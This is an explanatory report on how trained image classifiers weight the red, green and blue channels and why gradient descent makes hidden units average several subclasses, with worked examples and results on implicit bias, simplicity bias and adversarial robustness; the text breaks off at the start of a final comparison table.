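# How trained image classifiers use colour channels, and what their activations group together

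## How a convolutional network reads a colour image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "school bus". Convolutional neural networks drove the 2012 breakthrough on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, they remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside vision transformers, a newer design that compares patches of a picture with one another. A convolutional network learns to tell a dog from a bus through training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. Training also determines how much those answers depend on red, on green and on blue.

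The same training task can lead networks to rely on different colour channels. In a digital image, yellow is red plus green with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line on a black background through the red values, the green values or both, and each solution works equally well during training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, saw signs of all three among maze-running agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the training mazes.

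This report covers which colours a trained network uses and what its activations group together. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from picture to answer. An activation that rises for dogs may also rise for things that no person would group with dogs. Both topics involve the network's first layer, which adds red, green and blue into a single number.

### Three grids of numbers

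A digital colour image is a stack of three grids of equal size, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid, called a colour channel, holds one number per pixel, usually a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). The pixel (200, 180, 40) has a lot of red, nearly as much green and little blue, which people see as mustard yellow. Three equal numbers make a shade of grey.

The order of the grids is a convention that varies between software libraries. Birchfield (2026) warns in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that OpenCV, a popular image library, loads photographs with blue first and red last, while other Python imaging libraries use red first. If a program passes an OpenCV array directly to a network trained on red-first images, red and blue are swapped in every pixel. The program doesn't crash, because the array still has the right shape.

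### The first layer

The first layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Kernel number $k$, placed at position $p$, produces

$$a_k(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u}W_{k,c}(u)\,x_c(p+u)\Big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the three channels and $u$ over the offsets that the kernel covers, nine for a 3 × 3 kernel. $x_c(p+u)$ is the value of channel $c$ at the pixel offset by $u$ from $p$, and $W_{k,c}(u)$ is the weight that multiplies it. The bias $b_k$ is a constant. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Course notes from the University of Pisa write out the same sum over offsets and channels. PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the manual page for a standard software routine, gives the bias plus the sum over channels, without ReLU, which is a separate step.

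A unit is one element of a hidden layer. It computes a number from the layer below, and that number is its activation for the given input. The units that share kernel $k$ do the same calculation at different places, and their activations form a grid called a feature map. A feature is any property of the input that the computation responds to, whether or not people have a name for it. The University of Leeds' *Convolutional neural networks* gives the example of a vertical edge between a red region and a green one. The same page shows the first-layer kernels of AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet. These kernels are 11 pixels square, so each has 121 weights for each of the three colour channels, 363 in all, plus a bias.

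Each first-layer unit sums over the channels $c$ before applying the ReLU, so it can give different colours the same activation. For example, a kernel one pixel in size, with a weight of one third on each channel and no bias, gives (200 + 180 + 40)/3 = 140 for the mustard pixel. It also gives 140 for the grey (140, 140, 140) and the light blue (40, 180, 200). This unit therefore groups the three colours together, and the second layer, which receives only first-layer activations, cannot use it to tell them apart.

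The colour information can survive this mixing. A second unit, with weight 1 on red and −1 on blue, outputs 160 for the yellow and 0 for both the grey and the blue. Three active units with suitably different weights determine the three original values, just as three equations can determine three unknowns. The later layers don't, however, receive a separate grid of red values. Tahur (2022), in *Full Color Deep Networks*, describes the standard first layer as collapsing the colour dimension, and builds networks that preserve it by sliding their kernels along the colour axis as well as across the picture. PyTorch's routine mixes the channels by default, but it offers a simpler way to keep them apart, a "groups" setting that can give each channel its own kernels.

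### What training adjusts

Training starts from random weights. PyTorch by default draws the first-layer weights for all three channels from the same range, so at the outset only luck favours one channel over another. The network then processes a small batch of labelled images, and a loss function turns the mismatch between its outputs and the labels into one number, $L$. Gradient descent computes the slope of $L$ with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill:

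$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For a first-layer weight and a single image, the slope works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{k,c}(u)}=\sum_{p}\delta_k(p)\,x_c(p+u)$$

The factor $\delta_k(p)$ measures how much the loss would change if the total inside the ReLU rose slightly at position $p$, and it is zero wherever the ReLU outputs zero. It does not depend on the colour channel $c$, so the red, green and blue weights at one offset of a kernel get different updates only to the extent that the pixel values in the three grids differ.

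The loss is also relevant to what the activations group together, because it only compares outputs with training labels. A semantic class is a category as people understand it, such as "dog", and it may be finer or coarser than those labels. If the label is "animal", then dogs and cats are subclasses, which are distinct kinds of input that share one training label. A network can reach a low loss whether its units separate dogs from cats or respond to both.

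Several such solutions may give identical answers on the training images but different answers under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen afterwards. A camera with a warmer colour balance causes such a shift, as does the red–blue mix-up that Birchfield describes.

### Why the three channels resemble one another

In ordinary photographs, the colour channels carry much of the same information. *Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection* (Jäckl, Metz and colleagues, 2024) measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between channels in a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. A correlation of 1 means that one channel is an exact rising straight-line function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.89 between red and green, 0.89 between green and blue, and 0.77 between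 red and blue. In 1,000 images from COCO, another photograph collection, the figures were 0.91, 0.91 and 0.77. Squaring the ImageNet figure for red and green shows that a straight-line prediction of green from red accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in green.

Lighting is part of the reason, because a shadow lowers all three values at once and a bright lamp raises them. When Jäckl and colleagues moved the lamps away in computer-generated scenes, the red, green and blue values all shifted strongly, while hue and saturation changed only moderately. The surfaces themselves are the other part. In *Design of a Trichromatic Cone Array*, Garrigan, Ratliff and colleagues (2010) used 176 daylight photographs from Botswana to estimate the signals of the eye's three types of colour receptor, or cones. Signals from different types correlated nearly as strongly as signals from the same type.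 The researchers conclude that most surfaces, even those that people find vividly coloured, reflect light at many wavelengths.

Colour accounts for only a small share of the variance in ImageNet images. If the three channels are scaled to equal variance, their correlations imply that about 90 per cent of the total variance lies along a single direction, which is close to the plain average of the three and roughly represents brightness. The difference between red and blue accounts for about 8 per cent, and the contrast of green with the other two accounts for the remaining 2. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) reports the same broad pattern for simulated cone signals. The leading component adds the three cone types together, and it varies far more than the two components that compare them.

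A network that uses only outlines and shading loses little by taking them from a single colour channel, and the training images only weakly favour any particular channel. To distinguish yellow from grey, the network has to compare at least two channels.

### Two ways to measure channel sensitivity

Channel sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when one colour channel is altered and the others are left alone. Researchers can make that precise in two ways. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for some label on image $x$. The first measure takes a derivative:

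$$S_c(x)=\sum_p\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_c(p)}\right|$$

This adds up how steeply the score responds to a tiny change in channel $c$ at each pixel. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative responses at different pixels from cancelling. The second measure replaces the whole channel to give a new image $x'$, then records either the difference in score, $f(x)-f(x')$, or the loss of accuracy over a set of test images.

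The derivative of a score with respect to a channel can differ greatly from the effect of removing that channel. Suppose a network's score for "yellow line" at one pixel is the larger of the red and green values, which it can compute as green + ReLU(red − green). At (200, 180, 40) the score is 200, and its derivative is 1 for red and 0 for green. Extrapolating from the derivative predicts that setting red to zero will lower the score by 200, but the score falls by only 20, to the green value of 180. Setting green alone to zero changes nothing, and setting both to zero brings the score to zero. The derivative therefore suggests that green is irrelevant, and removing one channel at a time suggests that both nearly are, although the score depends entirely on the two together. Because the colour channels of photographs carry much of the same information, any real classifier could have this kind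 of backup, so a small effect from removing one channel is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

### What each replacement removes

The table shows the mustard pixel after each of four common replacements. The last three columns give the activations of three one-pixel units with no bias: one uses only green, one averages the channels, and one subtracts blue from red.

| Replacement | Pixel becomes | What it removes | Green only | Average | Red minus blue |
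|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (200, 180, 40) | Nothing | 180 | 140 | 160 |
| Red set to zero | (0, 180, 40) | The red grid, and some brightness with it | 180 | 73 | 0 |
| Green copied to all channels | (180, 180, 180) | The red and blue grids, hence all colour | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Red and blue swapped | (40, 180, 200) | No values, only their assignment to channels | 180 | 140 | 0 |
| Standard greyscale | about (170, 170, 170) | All differences between channels | 170 | 170 | 0 |

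The greyscale value is a weighted sum, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. (Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, print the red weight as 0.29, which would make the pixel 168.)

Setting red to zero tests whether the network can work without the red values, but a fall in a unit's activation doesn't necessarily mean that the unit responds more strongly to red than to other colours. The averaging unit weights all three channels equally, yet its activation falls by almost half because the pixel got darker. Many pipelines also subtract each channel's average before the first layer, so a zero inserted after that step represents average red rather than no red.

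Copying the green channel into the red and blue channels tests whether one channel is enough for the classifier. In the first-layer formula, this is equivalent to summing a unit's three kernels and applying the result to the green grid. If the kernels sum to zero, as they do in a unit that only compares channels, only the bias remains. Colour-opponent units, which are excited by some colours and inhibited by others, therefore lose most or all of their input. Greyscale conversion, the natural test of whether a classifier needs colour at all, affects these units in the same way but keeps the image's overall brightness, to which green contributes most.

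The swap keeps every number in the image and changes only which channel carries it, so it tests whether particular colours matter. It does not affect a network that reads only green, because it leaves the green channel in place. Singh and colleagues use a different operation, the "channel switch", which rotates all three channels. This turns the mustard pixel into the violet (180, 40, 200), and the green-only unit drops from 180 to 40.

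All four replacements also produce pictures unlike those in training, to different degrees. Singh and colleagues measured how far each altered set was from the originals on STL-10, a ten-class photograph collection, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.06 for greyscale, 0.1 for the channel switch and 0.3 for photographic negatives. A drop in accuracy on the altered images therefore doesn't show by itself whether the classifier lost a colour it relied on or is reacting to combinations of values absent from the training images.

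## Why training spreads weight over the colour channels

A model with no hidden layer is enough to show why training tends to use every colour channel that carries the signal. Take one pixel $x=(x_R,x_G,x_B)$, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, and let the output be the weighted sum $w\cdot x=w_Rx_R+w_Gx_G+w_Bx_B$. Training compares the output with a target $y$ through the squared error $L=\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$. The slope with respect to the weight on channel $c$ is

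$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=(w\cdot x-y)\,x_c$$

The term in brackets is the model's error. As in the first-layer slope, only the last factor differs between channels, so two channels with equal values get equal updates at every step, and a channel whose value is zero gets no update.

### One yellow pixel, three starting points

Suppose the only training example is pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), with target 1. Starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 to the red and green weights. The output is then 0.2, so the second step adds 0.08 to each. The error shrinks by a fifth with each step, and the weights approach (0.5, 0.5, 0).

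Many other weights fit the example just as well. Red and green need only add up to 1, and the blue weight can be anything. Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the start:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for yellow | Pure red | Pure green | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
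| (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

All three models have zero training error. But if the model answers "yellow" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, the two random starts lead to opposite answers for pure red.

The equal split also depends on red and green having equal values. When training starts with zero weights and uses a single example, the final weights are proportional to the pixel values, so each channel's contribution to the output is proportional to the square of its value. For the mustard pixel (200, 180, 40), red would contribute 54 per cent of the output, green 44 per cent and blue 2 per cent.

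### What survives from the random start

In each row of the table, training changed neither the difference between the red and green weights nor the blue weight. The second set of starting weights shows why. It is the sum of two parts, (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, −0.2, 0.2). The second part gives an output of zero for yellow, so it has no effect on the error and training never changes it. The final weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) plus this unchanged second part.

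The argument works for any number of examples. Each update is a sum of training inputs, multiplied by numbers that depend on the errors, so it cannot change the part of the weights perpendicular to all the training inputs. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) notes that this is true for a broad range of loss functions. For squared error, *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows that gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If the weights start at zero, this fit is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the yellow example, equal sharing gives the smallest sum, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whereas putting the whole weight on red gives 1. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that from any other start, the final distance from the minimum-norm solution is the length of the leftover, which is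 about 0.35 here.

Weight decay, a common training setting, gradually removes the leftover. It adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_R^2+w_G^2+w_B^2)$ to the loss, so each step also shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Fitting the training examples counteracts this shrinkage for the part of the weights that the fit depends on, but nothing counteracts it for the leftover. With $\lambda=0.1$, every starting point in the yellow example leads to about (0.476, 0.476, 0), which slightly undershoots the target. At realistic settings, such as $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, half of the leftover remains after 14,000 steps.

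Photographs contain many colours, so they constrain the weights in every direction, but in some directions only very weakly. In a linear model, the gap between the starting weights and the best weights along each direction closes at a rate proportional to the variance of the data along that direction. With centred channels and the ImageNet shares of variance given earlier, training that has closed 99 per cent of the gap for brightness has closed about a third for red against blue and only a tenth for green against the rest. A network that stops training at that point keeps most of the random differences between its starting channel weights.

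### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ with labels $y=\pm1$, instead of squared error. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and only their direction can converge. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews a result for linear classifiers: if a linear rule can separate the classes, the direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. For yellow against its negative, (−1, −1, 0), this solution again gives red and green equal weight, and the starting weights don't affect the limiting direction.

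Training can take a very large number of steps to get close to this limit. The leftover (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) stays constant while the shared part grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With steps of size 1, the shared part becomes ten times as long as the leftover in under a hundred steps, but takes about $10^{21}$ steps to become a hundred times as long. Vardi shows that, in general, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after $T$ steps is of order $1/\log T$.

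### What spreading gains and costs

Consider a white pixel, (1, 1, 1), and a classifier that answers "bright" when its output exceeds 0.5. Weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1, 0, 0) both give an output of 1. They differ in robust radius, the largest change to an input, measured as a distance, that the classifier withstands without changing its answer. For a linear classifier this is

$$r=\frac{w\cdot x-0.5}{\sqrt{w_R^2+w_G^2+w_B^2}}$$

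which is 0.87 for the equal weights and 0.5 for red alone. To reach the threshold, an attacker has to lower all three channels by 0.5 in the first case but only one in the second. The advantage depends on measuring the change as an ordinary distance. If the attacker may change every channel by up to a fixed amount, both classifiers fail at 0.5.

The drawback of spreading weight is that the output depends on all three channels. Setting any one channel to zero lowers the equal-weight classifier's output to 0.67, which still counts as bright, and setting any two to zero lowers it to 0.33, which does not. The red-only classifier fails if it loses red, but its output stays at 1 without green and blue. A fault in only the blue sensor would therefore shift every output of the equal-weight classifier but would not affect the red-only one.

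Equal weights are not the best choice if some channels are noisier than others. Suppose that each channel carries the same signal plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. Among weights that add up to 1, those that let the least noise through are

$$w_c=\frac{1/\sigma_c^2}{1/\sigma_R^2+1/\sigma_G^2+1/\sigma_B^2}$$

With noise variances of 1, 1 and 4 for red, green and blue, the best weights are (4/9, 4/9, 1/9), which give an output noise variance of 0.44. Equal weights give 0.67, and red alone gives 1. Training on enough noisy examples finds the right proportions, because independent noise adds $\tfrac12\sum_c\sigma_c^2w_c^2$ to the expected squared error. This term has the same form as weight decay, with a separate strength for each channel, so it also removes what remains of the random initial weights.

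### Adding hidden layers

Part of the linear argument holds exactly in deep networks, because the gradient for their first-layer weights has the same form as in a linear model. If every training image is grey, gradient descent without weight decay keeps the difference between a kernel's red and green weights at its random starting value, however many layers follow. The gradient also sums over training examples, so one unit can blend several kinds of object. The next section covers this effect, called feature averaging.

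What the rest of the weights do depends on the architecture. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, studied two-layer convolutional networks without ReLU. They asked how small the sum of squared weights can be for a network that computes a given function, since weight decay favours functions for which this sum is small. For kernels as large as the image, the minimum is

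$$2\sum_f\sqrt{|\hat w_R(f)|^2+|\hat w_G(f)|^2+|\hat w_B(f)|^2}$$

where $f$ runs over spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail, and $\hat w_c(f)$ is the network's overall weight on frequency $f$ in channel $c$. The researchers conclude that this "encourages similar weighting across channels" while favouring the use of few frequencies. For kernels one pixel in size, the minimum instead favours weight patterns that are multiples of one another across the channels. On grey images, both formulas make a function that reads one channel √3 times as expensive as one that divides the same weight equally among three.

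These results describe the network with the smallest weight norm, which gradient descent may not find. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the theorem connecting gradient descent to this network guarantees only a stationary point, where the slope is zero, not the true minimum.

A different network structure can concentrate weight on one channel instead of spreading it. In a diagonal network, each input passes through its own chain of weights before the network adds the results. In a simple version, the effective weight on channel $c$ is the square of a trained number, $w_c=u_c^2$. The slope for $u_c$ is then proportional to $u_c$, so larger numbers grow faster. Training on the yellow pixel therefore preserves the ratio of $u_R$ to $u_G$, whereas training the linear model preserved the difference between the two weights. Starting values of $u_R=0.02$ and $u_G=0.01$ lead to final weights of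 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green.

Small differences in the data also have a large effect. If the green value is 0.9 and the red value is 1, the linear model, starting from zero, ends with weights of 0.55 for red and 0.50 for green. The diagonal network ends at 0.81 and 0.21 when both numbers start at 0.001, and at 0.95 and 0.06 when both start at one millionth. This agrees with the theory in *Compressive Sensing* by Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) that diagonal networks with a small start come close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to contain many zeros. Vardi reports that as the starting values grow, the preference moves back towards the smallest sum of squared weights.

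Each kernel in an ordinary first layer adds the three colours together, so the layer is not diagonal. A network that processed each colour in separate layers and joined them late would be closer to the diagonal case. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyses late joining for different types of input, and explains mathematically why a network trained on several types at once can do worse than the best network trained on a single type.

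With a ReLU, training departs further from the linear result. A unit whose weights start at (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) has a total of −0.2 for yellow, so the ReLU's output and slope are both zero and the unit never learns the example. According to Vardi, even for a single ReLU unit, no formula like the minimum-norm one predicts which perfect fit training reaches, but if the weights start at zero, their final length is at most twice that of the shortest perfect fit.

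The typical case is better than this worst case. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that models with one or two ReLU units come close to the minimum-norm solution when the inputs are random and have far more dimensions than there are examples. A pixel's colour has only three dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show how a unit divides its weight among them. For larger networks, *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that training from a suitable starting point lands very close to the minimum-norm solution of a linear approximation to the network. Vardi cautions that this nearly linear regime leaves out feature learning, which seems crucial to the success of deep networks.

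### When the simplest feature wins

So far, the channels have carried the same signal in the same form. Colour and shape can also both predict a label, but using shape takes a more complicated rule. In such cases, training often favours the feature that allows a simpler rule, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature.

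Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and data with two useful features. The first equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is 0 for the negative class and either +1 or −1, at random, for the positive class. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly, yet after a few training steps the weights on the first are larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and those on the second have hardly changed. The linear slope suggests that this happens because, over the whole training set, the first feature always pushes its weight in the same direction, while the pushes from the second feature's positive and negative values cancel.

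Shah and colleagues found that standard image classifiers relied just as exclusively on one feature. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and trained four convolutional architectures on 50,000 such images. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the digits at random but did not change when they replaced the photographs at random, although one of the architectures classified the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy. In related tests on synthetic data, neither weight decay nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed the bias.

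This outcome is surprising given the maximum-margin results, because a classifier that combined all the features would have a larger margin, just as the equal weights did for the white pixel. But it doesn't contradict those results. For networks with hidden layers, they guarantee only a stationary point, and only after unlimited training, whereas Shah and colleagues stopped once the loss was small. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the early demonstrations were limited to partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

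*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) shows that the networks could have learned the ignored photographs. Yunis trained a four-layer network on the same stacked images, recorded the strongest directions in its weight matrices, and trained a fresh network that could not use those directions. After several rounds, the networks began to rely on the ignored photographs. The method failed on larger image classifiers, so Yunis replaced it with a related one.

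The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network learns the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels, counting the length of the rule plus the extra bits needed to correct its predictions on each example. Suppose that a colour rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.2 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs none. The colour rule gives the shorter total up to 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does beyond that. In tests with coloured digits, where shape determined the label and colour was a simpler but less reliable clue, networks moved between features in the predicted order. If two features predict the label equally well, as in the stacked images, more data does not favour switching.

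One of Shah and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with ideal compression. They gave networks 40,000 examples with one simple feature that allowed 95 per cent accuracy and 49 complex ones that each allowed 100 per cent. The networks relied only on the simple feature, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. The simple feature is uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 4,000 extra bits, and a short program could probably express one of the complex rules in fewer. In Marty and colleagues' theory, the number of bits needed to describe a rule can depend on the learner, so the complex rules may have long descriptions for these networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent work with a similar result for transformers, whose simplicity bias is strong enough that researchers can construct noisy datasets that the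 transformers fail to learn from.

For colour, simplicity bias mainly affects whether a network relies on colour or shape. It gives no reason to prefer red to green when both carry the same signal, but equal simplicity doesn't guarantee that a network will spread its weight over both. Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data whose features were all equally complex and equally predictive. Separately trained networks relied on different features, depending on their random start, and combining ten of them raised test accuracy from about 75 to about 95 per cent. The differences among the maze-running agents could have the same cause, or they could be leftovers like those the linear model preserves.

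## Why one hidden unit can respond to several kinds of object

When one training label covers several kinds of object, gradient descent can give a hidden unit the average of the weights that would suit each kind. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a small network and idealised data. If dogs and cats both carry the label "animal", such a unit responds equally to both. The network still labels ordinary examples almost perfectly, but reversing its answer can take a much smaller change to the input than it would if dogs and cats had separate units.

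### The data and the network

In this setting, each subclass is a cluster of examples around a centre. There are $k$ clusters, and the centre of cluster $j$ is $\mu_j$, a list of $d$ numbers. To make an example, Li and colleagues pick a cluster at random and add independent noise with variance 1 to each number in its centre. The centres all have length $\sqrt d$ and are orthogonal, so $\mu_i\cdot\mu_j = 0$ for any two different centres. Each cluster has one of two labels, plus or minus, and each label covers a sizeable share of the clusters.

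The network has one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{+,r}\cdot x+b_{+,r})-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{-,r}\cdot x+b_{-,r})$$

The $m$ positive units raise the output, the $m$ negative units lower it, and the sign of $f$ is the predicted label. The factor $1/m$ stays fixed. Gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts only the weights $w$ and the biases $b$, which start at very small random values.

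The main theorem states that training almost always brings every positive unit to nearly the same weights:

$$w_{+,r}\approx\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{d}$$

Here $J_+$ is the set of clusters with the plus label, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that grows during training. The negative units reach the same expression with the minus clusters. The sum is proportional to the average of the centres. A unit's weighted sum is therefore $\lambda$ at every centre under its own label and zero at every centre under the other. The approximation error is small even compared with a single cluster's contribution, so the average includes every cluster with the unit's label. Such a unit's activation indicates the label but not the subclass, although activations in practical networks can keep some subclass structure, as a later section describes.

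### How training reaches the average

At the start of training, the output is close to zero for every example, so the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the output has nearly the same size for each one. An example affects a unit's weights only if it activates the unit. A unit's random starting weights may point away from a cluster's centre, but the noise in each example is about as long as the centre, so at least a few examples from every cluster activate every unit.

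In the first step, the active plus examples pull each positive unit towards them, and the active minus examples push it away. Two examples from the same cluster share a centre, so their product is about $d$, far larger than the product of two examples from different clusters. A few active examples are therefore enough to turn a unit towards the rest of their cluster. Li and colleagues proved that after this step, every positive unit responds to every plus example in the training set, and every negative unit responds to every minus example.

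From then on, the ReLU no longer separates the plus clusters from one another, and all positive units get the same updates from them. Feedback keeps the clusters' shares of the weights nearly equal. If the output is 1 for examples from one plus cluster and 2 for those from another, the slopes of the logistic loss are 0.27 and 0.12, so the weight on the first cluster grows more than twice as fast until it catches up. Minus examples push a positive unit's total down only until the ReLU outputs zero, so the minus centres end up with almost no weight. As in the linear classifier of the previous section, the weights keep growing with the logarithm of the number of steps while their direction settles.

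### A short change that reverses the answer

Apart from a positive factor, the averaged network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)$$

At a plus centre, the first term is $d$ and the second is 0. Now subtract a fraction $\varepsilon$ of every plus centre from the input and add the same fraction of every minus centre. The first term falls by $\varepsilon d$ for each plus cluster, and the second rises by $\varepsilon d$ for each minus cluster. With $k$ clusters in all, the output becomes $d(1-\varepsilon k)$, which reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1/k$. The change then consists of $k$ orthogonal pieces, each of length $\sqrt d/k$, so its total length is

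$$\sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{k}=\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

Li and colleagues used ten clusters and $d=3072$ in their simulations, the number of values in a 32×32-pixel colour image. The distance to the decision boundary is then about 17.5. The centres lie $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, or about 78, so a classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand changes of up to about 39. No classifier could withstand larger changes at both of two centres with opposite labels.

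The noise in each example has a length of about 55, more than three times that of this change, but it hardly ever causes the network to misclassify the example. This is because random noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions and typically moves an example only about 1 unit along the direction that matters. A change aimed in that direction can cause a misclassification. The same change works on nearly every plus example, and its reverse works on the minus examples.

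The averaged network loses more robustness, relative to the nearest-centre rule, as the number of subclasses $k$ grows. The nearest-centre rule withstands changes $\sqrt{k/2}$ times as large as the averaged network does, a factor of 2.2 for ten subclasses and 22 for a thousand.

### Separate units and thresholds

Li and colleagues also describe a network that avoids the problem by giving each cluster its own unit:

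$$\sum_{j\in J_+}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mu_j\cdot x-\frac d2\Big)-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mu_j\cdot x-\frac d2\Big)$$

With a threshold of $d/2$, a unit is inactive unless the input matches its centre at least half as well as the centre matches itself. An ordinary example therefore activates only its own cluster's unit. A change spread thinly over all ten centres slightly lowers that unit's activation and leaves the other nine inactive.

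Separate units without thresholds offer much less protection. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, 2022) compared two networks for a set of $d$ orthogonal training examples. Both have one unit per example and output exactly 1 or −1 on each. In the network with thresholds, changes shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ never reverse an answer. In the network without them, a change of length $2\sqrt2$ is enough to reverse one, however large $d$ is. For $d=3072$, these lengths are 27.7 and 2.8.

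The comparison also explains why training tends not to find the thresholds. For a linear classifier, the maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 in the right direction. With a hidden layer, training still leads towards a stationary point of this smallest-weights problem, but small weights no longer guarantee a boundary far from the training examples. The network with thresholds needs weights twice as large as the other network's, plus biases, to produce the same outputs, so it is worse by the measure that training tends to improve.

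Vardi and colleagues proved that for nearly orthogonal training examples, every such stationary point is fragile, regardless of the number of hidden units. Their theorem covers at most about $d/3$ examples, but their simulations used up to $d^{1.5}$. One small change still reversed the answer for all examples at or near the minimum margin, which made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

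### From fragile networks to averaged units

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to clusters and to examples outside the training set. They showed that once the training loss is low enough, further training leads to a network that labels new examples correctly but fails under a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, even though another network exists that withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$. The harmful change depends only on the clusters, so it works on nearly all examples and on every network that the training could reach. This is consistent with observations that a single pattern can mislead a practical classifier on many images, and that a pattern made for one classifier often misleads others.

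The proof uses properties of the end point of unlimited training and does not identify what each unit computes there. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that if the starting weights are small, the network converges to one average per label. They tested this with ten clusters, 1,000 inputs and 2,000 hidden units, and found that each unit with a large contribution lined up with one of the two averages. Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture for their own setting, which differs slightly because Min and Vidal also train the second layer. This proof covers a finite number of steps, so the averaging doesn't depend on unlimited training.

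Min and Vidal also proposed a remedy, which replaces the ReLU with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary ReLU. A larger $p$ reduces the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights, and this alters the early phase of training, when units change direction but stay small. In that phase, each active centre under a unit's label pulls on it with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them.

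Suppose a unit's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with one centre and 0.6 with another. With $p=1$, the two pulls are equal, so the unit turns towards the average. With $p=2$, their ratio is 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the unit's current direction, so it doesn't turn. With $p=3$, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, so the unit turns towards the nearer centre. Min and Vidal conjecture that from $p=3$ up to some limit, training produces units that each respond to a single subclass. At very high powers, nearly all activations and gradients vanish and training stalls.

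The table compares the distance from a plus centre to the decision boundary across the idealised networks, for $d=3072$ and equal numbers of plus and minus clusters.

| Hidden units | Distance | 10 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
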